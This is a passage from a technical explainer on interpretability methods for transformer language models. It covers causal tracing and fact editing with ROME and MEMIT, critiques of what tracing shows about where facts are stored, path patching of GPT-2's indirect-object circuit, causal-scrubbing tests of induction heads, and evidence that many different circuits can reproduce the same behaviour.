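Meng and colleagues averaged the three traces over the same 1,000 facts as before. When they severed the MLPs at the last subject token, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. They placed this transition at about layer 18 and found no such transition when they severed attention. They interpret this to mean that the MLPs below that layer build a representation that later MLPs use as a lookup key, and that from there on the MLP outputs serve as the values that attention collects.

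Many individual facts follow the average pattern, in which the effect of early states disappears without the MLPs and the effect of later states survives. Some do not. The decisive word was "Mitsubishi" for the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died, and in one of these two cases the last subject token had a negative effect. In another example, the last subject token had only a weak effect and no other subject token had a strong one. Severing the MLPs at the last subject token can reveal little about such prompts, because that token had hardly any effect to begin with. The average curve mixes these prompts with the typical ones.

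Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on their fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which judges whether short statements are plausible. They corrupted the subject, verb or object and traced the last token of the corrupted word. In the early layers, there was again a clear gap between the effects with and without the MLPs severed. On one of their two datasets, the effect peaked at layer 5 for subjects and verbs and at layer 12 for objects, both earlier than the peak for encyclopedic facts in the original GPT-2 XL. So the layers where MLPs matter seem to depend on the task and the traced word as well as the architecture.

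### GPT-J and the choice of layers to edit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for changing thousands of facts in a model by altering its MLP weights, and used severed traces to choose which layers to alter. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the traces covered 501 facts that the model completed correctly. Severing the MLPs at the last subject token again greatly reduced the causal effect, though the reduction was smaller after layer 8. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, where the gap between the ordinary and severed traces was largest, and layers 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX.

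ROME, an earlier method by the same group, altered a single layer. The new method spreads each change over the whole range because every MLP in it adds to the same residual stream. The experimenter first finds the state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The MLP at layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, the MLP at layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes about equally.

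Choosing layers from the curve takes some judgement. Gupta and colleagues describe MEMIT's rule as taking the layer with the highest effect in the severed trace and the four layers before it. Meng and colleagues instead describe it as taking the layers with the largest gap, and their range for GPT-J has six layers.

Early attention at the last subject token had a strong effect in GPT-J, which did not fit Meng and colleagues' account of MLPs. In their first study, they considered two explanations. Attention might play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or it might have to assemble the subject's name within a layer or two because the models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. When they later severed attention in GPT-J, the curve did not shift, so they concluded that early attention probably recognises and assembles the name and that attention at this token is not an important mediator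 of recall.

This test provides weaker evidence about attention than it appears to. Suppose the experimenter restores the state at "le" in layer 2 but leaves the states at "The", "Space" and "Need" corrupted. In a clean run, attention at "le" would collect the rest of the name from those tokens. Here it can collect only corrupted information, so freezing it changes little. An MLP at "le", by contrast, takes its input only from "le". Restoring that state gives the next MLP nearly the same input as in a clean run, and freezing the MLP removes its whole response to that input. We would therefore expect freezing MLPs to have a larger effect than freezing attention, even if the model needed early attention to recall the fact.

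The experiment does support the narrower claim that once the state at the last subject token is clean, the answer depends little on further attention at that token. The account of recall by MLPs requires this for layers at which the model has already assembled the name. But the strong early effect in GPT-J came from restoring the attention outputs themselves, which carry clean information from the other subject tokens, and severing attention does not test their contribution.

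### What the gap implies

The gap between the ordinary and the severed effect must close by the last layer of GPT-2 XL, whatever the MLPs do, because restoring a state there leaves no later MLPs to freeze and the two runs are identical. Restoring a state in the first layer leaves 47 MLPs to freeze. If every MLP mattered equally, the gap would narrow steadily from the first layer to the last. Therefore, only the layer at which the gap closes can be evidence that the middle layers have a special role.

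The gap can also close, without being very informative, because attention has already copied the subject's information to the end of the prompt. The state at "le" then no longer matters, and restoring it has little effect with or without MLPs. The informative layers are those where the ordinary effect is still large and freezing the MLPs hardly reduces it. Typical traces from GPT-2 XL include such layers. A state restored at layer 18 has 29 MLPs above it, and their responses add little to its effect. GPT-J still has 19 MLPs above layer 8, where its gap begins to shrink.

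The two curves in the attention comparison also have to meet at the top, but they do not separate lower down, so the need to converge cannot by itself create a gap. However, the comparison does not show where the MLP gap should close.

The change in the severed effect from one layer to the next is a better guide to location. Restoring layer $l$ and severing everything above it gives the next state a clean base but a corrupted MLP output. Restoring layer $l+1$ instead gives that state clean MLP and attention outputs. The MLPs further up stay frozen in both cases, so any rise in the severed effect is due to the clean outputs of layer $l+1$. In GPT-2 XL, the severed effect is close to zero in the lowest layers and substantial in later ones, so the layers in between must contribute something needed for the answer. The rise alone doesn't show whether the MLPs or attention caused it, but attention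 had a much smaller effect at this token in the ordinary traces, so the MLPs are the likelier source.

Freezing raises another difficulty, because it does more than withhold the MLPs' help. The frozen outputs come from a run in which the model saw a noisy subject, and they may actively favour a wrong answer. A toy calculation shows why this matters. Let the restored state carry 2 units of evidence for "Seattle", and let three MLPs come after it:

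| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each MLP adds, given a clean state | 1 | 0 |
| Each MLP adds, given a corrupted state | 0 | −1 |
| Evidence without severing | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Evidence with MLPs severed | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Gap | 3 | 3 |

The MLPs in model A retrieve something about the building, while those in model B contribute nothing on a clean prompt and only harm the prediction on a corrupted one. Severing the MLPs produces the same gap in both models, and the same layer-by-layer rise in the severed effect. The path-specific effect is correct in both, because part of the clean state's influence does pass through the MLPs, but it reflects recall only in model A. In a real transformer, the gap also includes an interaction between the restored state and the MLPs' responses, so it is not just the effect of the path through the MLPs.

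Freezing attention also adds corrupted vectors to a clean state, but this reduces the effect only slightly, so not every corrupted vector wipes out the effect. This result does not rule out model B, because attention at "le" would have written largely corrupted information even without freezing. The severed MLP trace contains a better control, because a state restored at layer 18 keeps most of its effect even though every later MLP adds a corrupted output. Corrupted MLP outputs are therefore not destructive in general. But some of these outputs arrive after attention has already read the state, and corrupted outputs from the middle layers might carry more misleading information about the subject than later ones.

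We could tell models A and B apart by freezing the MLPs at their average outputs over many unrelated prompts. If those averages favoured no particular city, the gap would stay at 3 in model A and fall to 0 in model B.

### From a path to a storage place

Beyond their claim about paths, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs, which on their account recall facts about the subject, also store those facts in their weights. They conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well.

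The severed trace is compatible with this hypothesis but leaves much of it untested. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the words that indicate a location come after "le", so the MLPs at "le" cannot use them to select which property to retrieve. They might retrieve many properties, including the city. Or they might turn the name into a more useful description of the building, from which attention heads or later MLPs then derive "Seattle". In both cases, the effect of early states would depend on the MLPs at "le".

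To test the hypothesis in the weights, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W_2$, as a memory that converts keys into values. The key is the vector of neuron activations that $W_2$ receives, and the value is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the experimenter first computes the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over several contexts. An optimisation then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at the last subject token. The final step changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

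$$\hat W_2 = W_2 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_2 k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and is estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. Including it keeps the outputs for other keys as close as possible to their original values.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the true one in essentially all of the original prompts and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. When Meng and colleagues varied the layer and the token, edits succeeded best at the last subject token, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18. They took this agreement with the traces as evidence that they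 had found where and how the model stores facts. Their tests of MEMIT in GPT-J also supported the choice of location, since edits to late MLPs or to attention performed considerably worse than edits to the MLPs they had selected.

However, successful editing is weaker evidence of storage than it may seem. The optimisation that produces $v_*$ finds a vector that forces the new answer from the chosen location, without using any information about where the model stores the old fact. An edit can therefore succeed by overriding a fact stored elsewhere. The choice of layer also matters for reasons unrelated to storage. A change at the last subject token must come before attention reads that token, so late edits should fail wherever the original fact is stored. The best layer also varies with the editing method. For the ordinary fine-tuning baseline, Meng and colleagues chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL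 and layer 21 in GPT-J because editing there best preserved neighbouring facts. Both layers are outside the ranges that tracing identified.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

The average results of tracing and editing agreed. If tracing finds where a model stores a particular fact, and that is the best place to edit it, then edits should work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on individual facts.

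They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens, as a fraction of the total effect. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, ranging from the first to the last. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

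Tracing effects and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 5 (counting from zero), where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with a strong trace there. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that MEMIT edits, yet edits inside that range could still change them.

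ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. The remaining layers leave little variation for any measure to explain. Because nearly every edit scored close to the maximum, we would expect a weak correlation even if tracing did locate the facts.

Hase and colleagues found the same result with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. Besides inserting false answers, they erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the answer it had produced for a noisy subject. In the variant most like causal tracing, which they called fact forcing, they added noise to the subject and edited the weights so that the model gave the right answer anyway. Across all combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success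 on average, leaving much for another predictor to explain. Tracing effects explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Their strongest positive relationship with success was in fact forcing by fine-tuning, where they added about 3 points. The main conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for other measures of success, and when the researchers traced only the last subject token.

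Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP representations at the last subject token, and they note that editing there works better on average than editing at other tokens. Their explanation is that tracing finds where representations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can best alter the output. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer might then override what five or ten other layers have accumulated.

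This conflicts less with the original hypothesis than it may seem to, because Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that the middle MLPs were interchangeable stores of facts. If they are, editing success should not depend on which middle layer holds the old fact. But the conjecture does not account for edits that succeed far above the middle layers. The two groups also disagree about how surprising such flexibility would be. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that exchanging a transformer's layers changes its behaviour only slightly, whereas Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

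The experiment also has little bearing on the severed trace, because Hase and colleagues compared editing success with ordinary traces of MLP outputs, not with how much severing reduces the effect for each fact. Their result weakens the argument that successful edits show where facts are stored, and the case for using traces to choose layers. It doesn't show that early states can act without later MLPs.

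The work on common sense supports this caution about layers. Gupta and colleagues searched over many ranges of layers rather than relying on the trace alone, partly because of what Hase and colleagues had found. On one dataset, the trace for objects peaked at layer 12 of GPT-2 XL, but the best edit at the object changed layers 3 to 5. Editing also altered the traces. In statements corrected by an edit at the verb, the highest indirect effect at the last verb token was 0.468 in probability, compared with 0.200 in a model corrected by fine-tuning. An edit can thus create a strong trace where it is made, so we can't infer from a strong trace after an edit where the model stored information before it.

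### Facts, grammar and the word "knowledge"

If middle-layer MLPs had a special role in recalling facts, we might expect traces of other abilities to differ from traces of facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary causal tracing, with Meng and colleagues' settings, to grammatical agreement. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "those horses", the division between early MLP effects and late attention effects disappeared. For agreement between subject and verb, the order was reversed, with attention having its strongest effect at about layer 25 and MLPs at layers 30 to 35.

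The division was not strict for facts either. Niu and colleagues reproduced the average separation between MLPs and attention but found that MLPs also had a weaker effect at the late site. They point to one of Meng and colleagues' examples in which MLPs matter at both sites. They conclude that the models process information in phases, but that the tasks of MLPs and attention vary more than the original account allowed. These were ordinary traces, so they do not show whether severing would produce a similar gap for grammar. But they are evidence against treating the pattern found for encyclopedic facts as a general account of how a transformer recalls things.

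Niu and colleagues also tested what ROME changes when it succeeds. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". When the prompt was reversed, the edited model still called Rome the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". On test sets of several hundred edits, ROME nearly always changed the answer to the original prompt, in both GPT-2 XL and the larger LLaMA-2 7B, but it performed much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in how words follow one another, rather than knowledge.

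This dispute is partly about words. Meng and colleagues had stated that their edits work in one direction, and that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" requires a separate edit. If a model stores the two directions separately, a correctly placed edit should change one and leave the other alone. In that case, failure on reversed statements shows that the stored association is narrower than a person's knowledge of the fact, but not that it is stored elsewhere. The failure on synonyms is harder to reconcile with the storage hypothesis. If the middle layers looked up facts by the meaning of the subject, "toothache" and "tooth pain" should produce similar keys, and an edit to one should carry over to the other.

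Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues' reassessment of causal tracing but reject its conclusion that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not help us change its behaviour. They think the edits fall short because the understanding behind them is incomplete. Meng and colleagues describe two steps, retrieval by MLPs and copying by attention, but ROME alters only the first. Niu and colleagues call for studying the whole circuit that produces an answer. Severing cannot reveal this circuit, because it freezes all the later MLPs at a token together and does not show which component passes information to which.

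## Path patching: testing the routes between components

Path patching changes what one component of a model, the sender, passes to another, the receiver, and measures how much the output changes. It can show that one attention head acts through another, which severing cannot. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

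The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to discard any name that occurs twice in the sentence and give the one that remains. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts built from templates. Wang and colleagues measured the output by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before conversion to probabilities. It averaged 3.56. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and nothing singled out a right answer.

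### The procedure

Wang and colleagues take the clean run as the baseline and let the corruption through one connection only, so their path patching is a form of noising. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations.
2. Start the clean run again. Give the sender its corrupted output and freeze every other attention head at its clean output.
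3. Recompute the MLPs and the layer normalisation, and record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it recomputed.
5. Subtract the resulting logit difference from that of the clean run.

With $S$ for the sender, $H$ for the other heads and $R$ for the receiver,

$$\tilde r = R\left(a, S(a'), H(a)\right), \qquad \text{effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, \tilde r)$$

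The receiver can be one input of an attention head, the same input of several heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its prediction. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large fall in the logit difference means the connection carries something the model needs for the right answer.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, so they cannot pass on the sender's change, but the MLPs still can. A "direct" effect therefore includes every route from sender to receiver through the residual stream and MLPs, and excludes only routes through other heads.

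In the two small networks from earlier, the measured effect depends heavily on whether we label $f_1$ an attention head or an MLP, even though the equations stay the same. Let $f_0$ be the sender and the output the receiver, and start from the clean run, where both networks give 20. If $f_1$ is an attention head, we freeze it, and corrupting $f_0$ lowers the output by 2 in network 1 and by 6 in network 2. If $f_1$ is an MLP, we recompute it, and the output falls by 14 in network 1 and by 18 in network 2.

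Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond because they were studying how heads move information between positions, which MLPs cannot do. As a result, the connections they measured between heads include any processing by MLPs. This processing is substantial in GPT-2 small. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but knocking out all of them together reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

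Papers use these terms differently. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) apply what they call path patching to a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. They compute a head's "direct effect" by running the model on a corrupted input with that head set to its clean value. Their definition does not freeze the later heads, so what they measure is an indirect effect, expressed as a fraction of the total effect.

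### Queries, keys and values

An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways. It computes a query $q_i$ from the state at the position it writes to, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the state at each position it can read. Leaving out a constant that scales the dot products, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r)}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

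The query and the keys determine how much attention each position gets, and the values determine what the head copies from there. A sender can affect a receiving head through any of these three inputs, and path patching can test them separately by altering only one at a time. An effect through the query means that the sender helps determine which position the receiver attends to, while an effect through the values means that it supplies content for the receiver to copy.

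### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, repeatedly looking for heads that affect the ones they had already found. They name each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Five positions matter in the example: "Mary", the first "John", the word after it ("went"), the second "John", and the final "to", from which the model predicts the next word.

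With the final state as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect. Corrupting what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contribute to the output greatly lowered the logit difference. These heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the researchers called these heads name movers. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and corrupting their contribution raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

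The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so Wang and colleagues next investigated why they attend to "Mary". They patched only the name movers' queries. They had already seen that the values copy names, and they expected the keys at "Mary" to contain little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. This reasoning is plausible, but they did not test the keys or values here. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a clear effect through the queries. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from the subject.

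The S-inhibition heads write at the final "to" but attend mainly to the second "John", so something at that position must carry the information that the name is repeated. Path patching into their values identified four heads. Two, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, in this case "went". This requires an earlier head to have marked "went" as the word after "John". Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" located two heads that do this, 2.2 and 4.11.

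The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Acts through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values and keys of S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | values and keys of S-inhibition heads |
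| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of name movers |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | output, lowering the right answer |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | output, mainly when the name movers are missing |

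Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 were found only by patching paths into the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and their attention patterns are less clear-cut than those of the other heads in their groups.

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries, but not whether they supply the name to avoid, its position, or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when they replaced the name but kept the position, and to −0.99 when they kept the name but swapped the position. So the heads convey both, and position matters more. The position signal appears to come from the induction and duplicate-token heads, since altering it in their outputs produced at least 88% of the fall caused by altering it in the S-inhibition heads.

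If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues added a sentence with a second "Mary" to the prompts. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead did not have this effect. The result fits their account, though they concede that someone could have come up with these prompts without knowing the circuit.

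Researchers have since used the same way of working backwards on other tasks. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They found a head that lowers the score of "B", which would otherwise compete with the right answer, "C". Using path patching, they traced the head's input back to four induction heads at the second "B", which again detect a repetition.

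### Hypotheses as sets of paths

Patching connections one at a time identifies the important ones, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour they explain together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to measure this. In their method, a hypothesis is a set of paths $P$ that supposedly suffice for a behaviour on a given set of inputs. With Treeify, the paths in $P$ get the clean input and all the others get the corrupted, or counterfactual, input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

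Let $Y_P(a, a')$ be the output of this mixed run and let $\delta$ measure the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect is

$$\mathrm{AUE}(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(Y(a),\, Y_P(a,a')\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over pairs of clean and counterfactual inputs. Dividing it by the average total effect gives the proportion explained:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(Y(a),\, Y(a')\right)\right], \qquad \text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(P)}{\mathrm{ATE}}$$

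Suppose someone claims that the two small networks don't need the route from $f_0$ through $f_1$ because the other three paths suffice. With the clean run as the baseline, that route has an effect of 12 out of 20 in both networks, so the hypothesis explains only the remaining 8, or 40%. The score is always 100% for the hypothesis that all paths matter and 0% for the hypothesis that none do. It can fall below zero if the mixed run's output is further from the clean output than the fully corrupted run's output is.

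The unexplained effect takes the difference on each example before averaging, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Wang and colleagues instead compared the average logit difference of their circuit with that of the whole model, which allows such errors to cancel. But the unexplained effect is still an average, so it can be small even if the hypothesis fails badly on a few inputs. The proportion explained also depends on its denominator, which can be very large if $\delta$ is the difference in loss. When the model is usually right and very confident, the corrupted run has a very large loss, and even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%.

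### What the test taught about induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried their method on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They had used attention patterns to identify a previous-token head, 0.0, and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. Elhage and colleagues had described how such heads could work together. When a text contains token A, then B, and later A again, the previous-token head marks B as the token after A. At the second A, an induction head finds that mark and copies B into the prediction.

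The test used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, with other texts from the same collection as counterfactual inputs. The output was the model's loss on the actual next token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept all paths outside the two induction heads clean and defined 0% as the score of a hypothesis in which no path through those heads matters. The percentages therefore cover only what these two heads do.

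The first hypothesis was the textbook mechanism, in which the induction head's query comes directly from the embedding of the second A, its value directly from the embedding of B, and its key from the previous-token head. In an example from a song lyric, this amounts to 15 paths, 13 of them for the key, because the previous-token head may read any token up to B. The hypothesis explained only 28.2%. Tested separately, with the other two inputs intact, the claim about the value explained 64.1%, the one about the key 53.3%, and the one about the query 48.7%. The two heads did use this mechanism, but they also used other information.

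Some first-layer heads attend largely to the token at their own position. Their output is little more than a transformed copy of that token's embedding, and an induction head could learn to read this copy too. Adding these paths raised the score for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%. The score for the key rose only to 55.8%, in a version that also excluded tokens before A. Together, the three positional hypotheses explained 48.6%. The induction heads therefore depend mostly on the expected tokens for their queries and values, but they receive them by more routes than the textbook account includes.

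The weak result for the key suggested that tokens before A also matter. An induction head might match a sequence of several tokens, which would identify the right precedent more reliably. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let the key and the query use a window of three tokens, the proportion explained rose to 55.2%.

By then, the hypothesis included every path that induction should need, so they looked at individual tokens to see where it failed. It did badly on words such as "Newport" that had occurred earlier in the text, even where the preceding words did not match. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. To do this, the head's key must contain information about the token it may copy, but the previous hypothesis had excluded the paths that carry this information. Including them raised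 the score to 73.5%.

Separate tests of the three-token hypothesis support this reading. On tokens where induction helps, it left 0.219 of an effect of 0.907 unexplained, or about a quarter. On uncommon repeated tokens, it left 0.777 of 1.444, or more than half. (The same comparison implies about 44% explained on the full dataset instead of 55.2%, so the contrast between the two subsets is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

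The score must reach 100% once the hypothesis includes every path, so a rising score alone is not strong evidence. The steps are informative because each added a small group of paths for a stated reason, and one of them, the positional key, barely raised the score. The initial failure was also useful because it showed how much was missing from the textbook account, which attention patterns alone would have supported.

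### The choice of graph

A path exists only relative to a graph, and we can draw the same network as many different graphs. If each attention layer is one node, we can't test hypotheses about individual heads, and if each head is one node for the whole prompt, we can't test hypotheses about individual tokens, such as the positional ones that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state. They also describe finer divisions, such as splitting an activation into its average and the deviation from it. Redrawing the graph in these ways doesn't affect the model's output, but it changes which routes an experimenter can open or close.

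The graph must also match the architecture. In GPT-2, the MLP takes as input the residual stream after attention in the same layer has added to it, so every head has an edge to the MLP in its own layer. GPT-J and the Pythia models compute attention and MLP in parallel from the same state, so they have no such edge. Reusing a GPT-2 graph for Pythia would mean testing routes that Pythia does not have.

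Layer normalisation is harder to assign to a path. It rescales the residual stream before every module and before the output, so the size of each contribution depends on all the others. Suppose the stream has 3 units in a direction that favours "Mary" and 4 in an unrelated direction at right angles to it, and normalisation divides the sum by its length, 5. The "Mary" part becomes 0.6. Without the unrelated part, the length is 3 and the "Mary" part becomes 1. So a head that writes only in the unrelated direction affects the answer if we recompute the normalisation, but has no effect if we freeze the scale at its clean value. In a real model, with hundreds of dimensions and many contributions, a single head usually changes the length much less.

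Wang and colleagues recompute the normalisation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat each normalisation as part of the head that follows it, so a path that skips a head skips its normalisation too. The choice may affect the size of contributions more than their meaning. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) used gradients to calculate which directions in a model's activations matter for several tasks, once with layer normalisation and once without. The cosine similarity between the two versions, which is 1 for identical directions, was never below 0.998. But they measured only direction, and patching effects also depend on size.

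Even with a fixed graph, a test can keep edges that the hypothesized circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing a circuit. One keeps only the circuit's edges, and the other keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. The second raised circuits' measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes the second test may include the right sending components, but the test provides little evidence about where their outputs need to go.

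### What a passed test supports

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the limits of their measure with a majority vote. Suppose five identical components each vote on the answer and the majority decides. A hypothesis that includes any three of them has an unexplained effect of zero, because the two that receive the counterfactual input cannot change the majority. All ten possible sets of three therefore pass, and the test cannot rank one above another. Each set suffices for the behaviour but omits two components that the model uses. The hypothesis with all five is complete but scores no better, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would by default prefer one of the smaller ones.

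Real networks can behave similarly if several components supply overlapping evidence to a function that levels off. On prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, two of its 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the effect and eight recovered 98.0%, though the other 136 may still contribute.

Wang and colleagues had run into the same problem in the indirect-object circuit. To test whether the circuit's 26 heads were sufficient, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages on corrupted prompts. The circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model, so by this measure half of the 26 heads were unnecessary.

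They therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit $C$ contains everything that the model $M$ uses for the task, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should affect them equally. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the quantity

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. The majority vote shows why this works. If we remove one voter from a circuit of three, the other two lose to the three corrupted votes outside the circuit, whereas the full model still has four good votes.

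The smaller circuit failed this test when Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads. The larger circuit, with 26 heads, passed when they removed random sets or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the larger circuit is also incomplete. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups in ways they could not interpret.

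A passed test also applies only to the inputs tested. A path can be unimportant on those inputs because it never varies or because another path cancels it. The corrupted indirect-object prompts keep the grammar of the originals, so the circuit omits anything that only recognises the grammar. The sample may also miss rare inputs on which a hypothesis fails.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

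In a majority vote, many circuits will obviously pass. Research since 2025 has examined how common this is in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true, many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Even a single circuit allowed several interpretations of which logical operations its neurons performed, all consistent with their activations.

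In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2, using a graph of more than 32,000 edges. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. After 20 searches, the circuits had 11 edges in common out of 7,382.

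The smallest circuit they found has three edges. It leads from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output, and it was right 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally lowers the score of the right answer. With its queries and keys set to zero, the head probably attends equally to every token, so it lowers the score of "John" twice and of "Mary" only once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This would show that a circuit can be sufficient for a task and still misrepresent how the intact model does it, since in that model the head attends mainly to "Mary".

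Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is indispensable. In the full model, removing any one of these three edges did leave accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Their search also found no good circuit for the whole task when it had to avoid all three edges, and it succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. Their evidence against a single correct circuit is therefore stronger than their evidence against a shared core.

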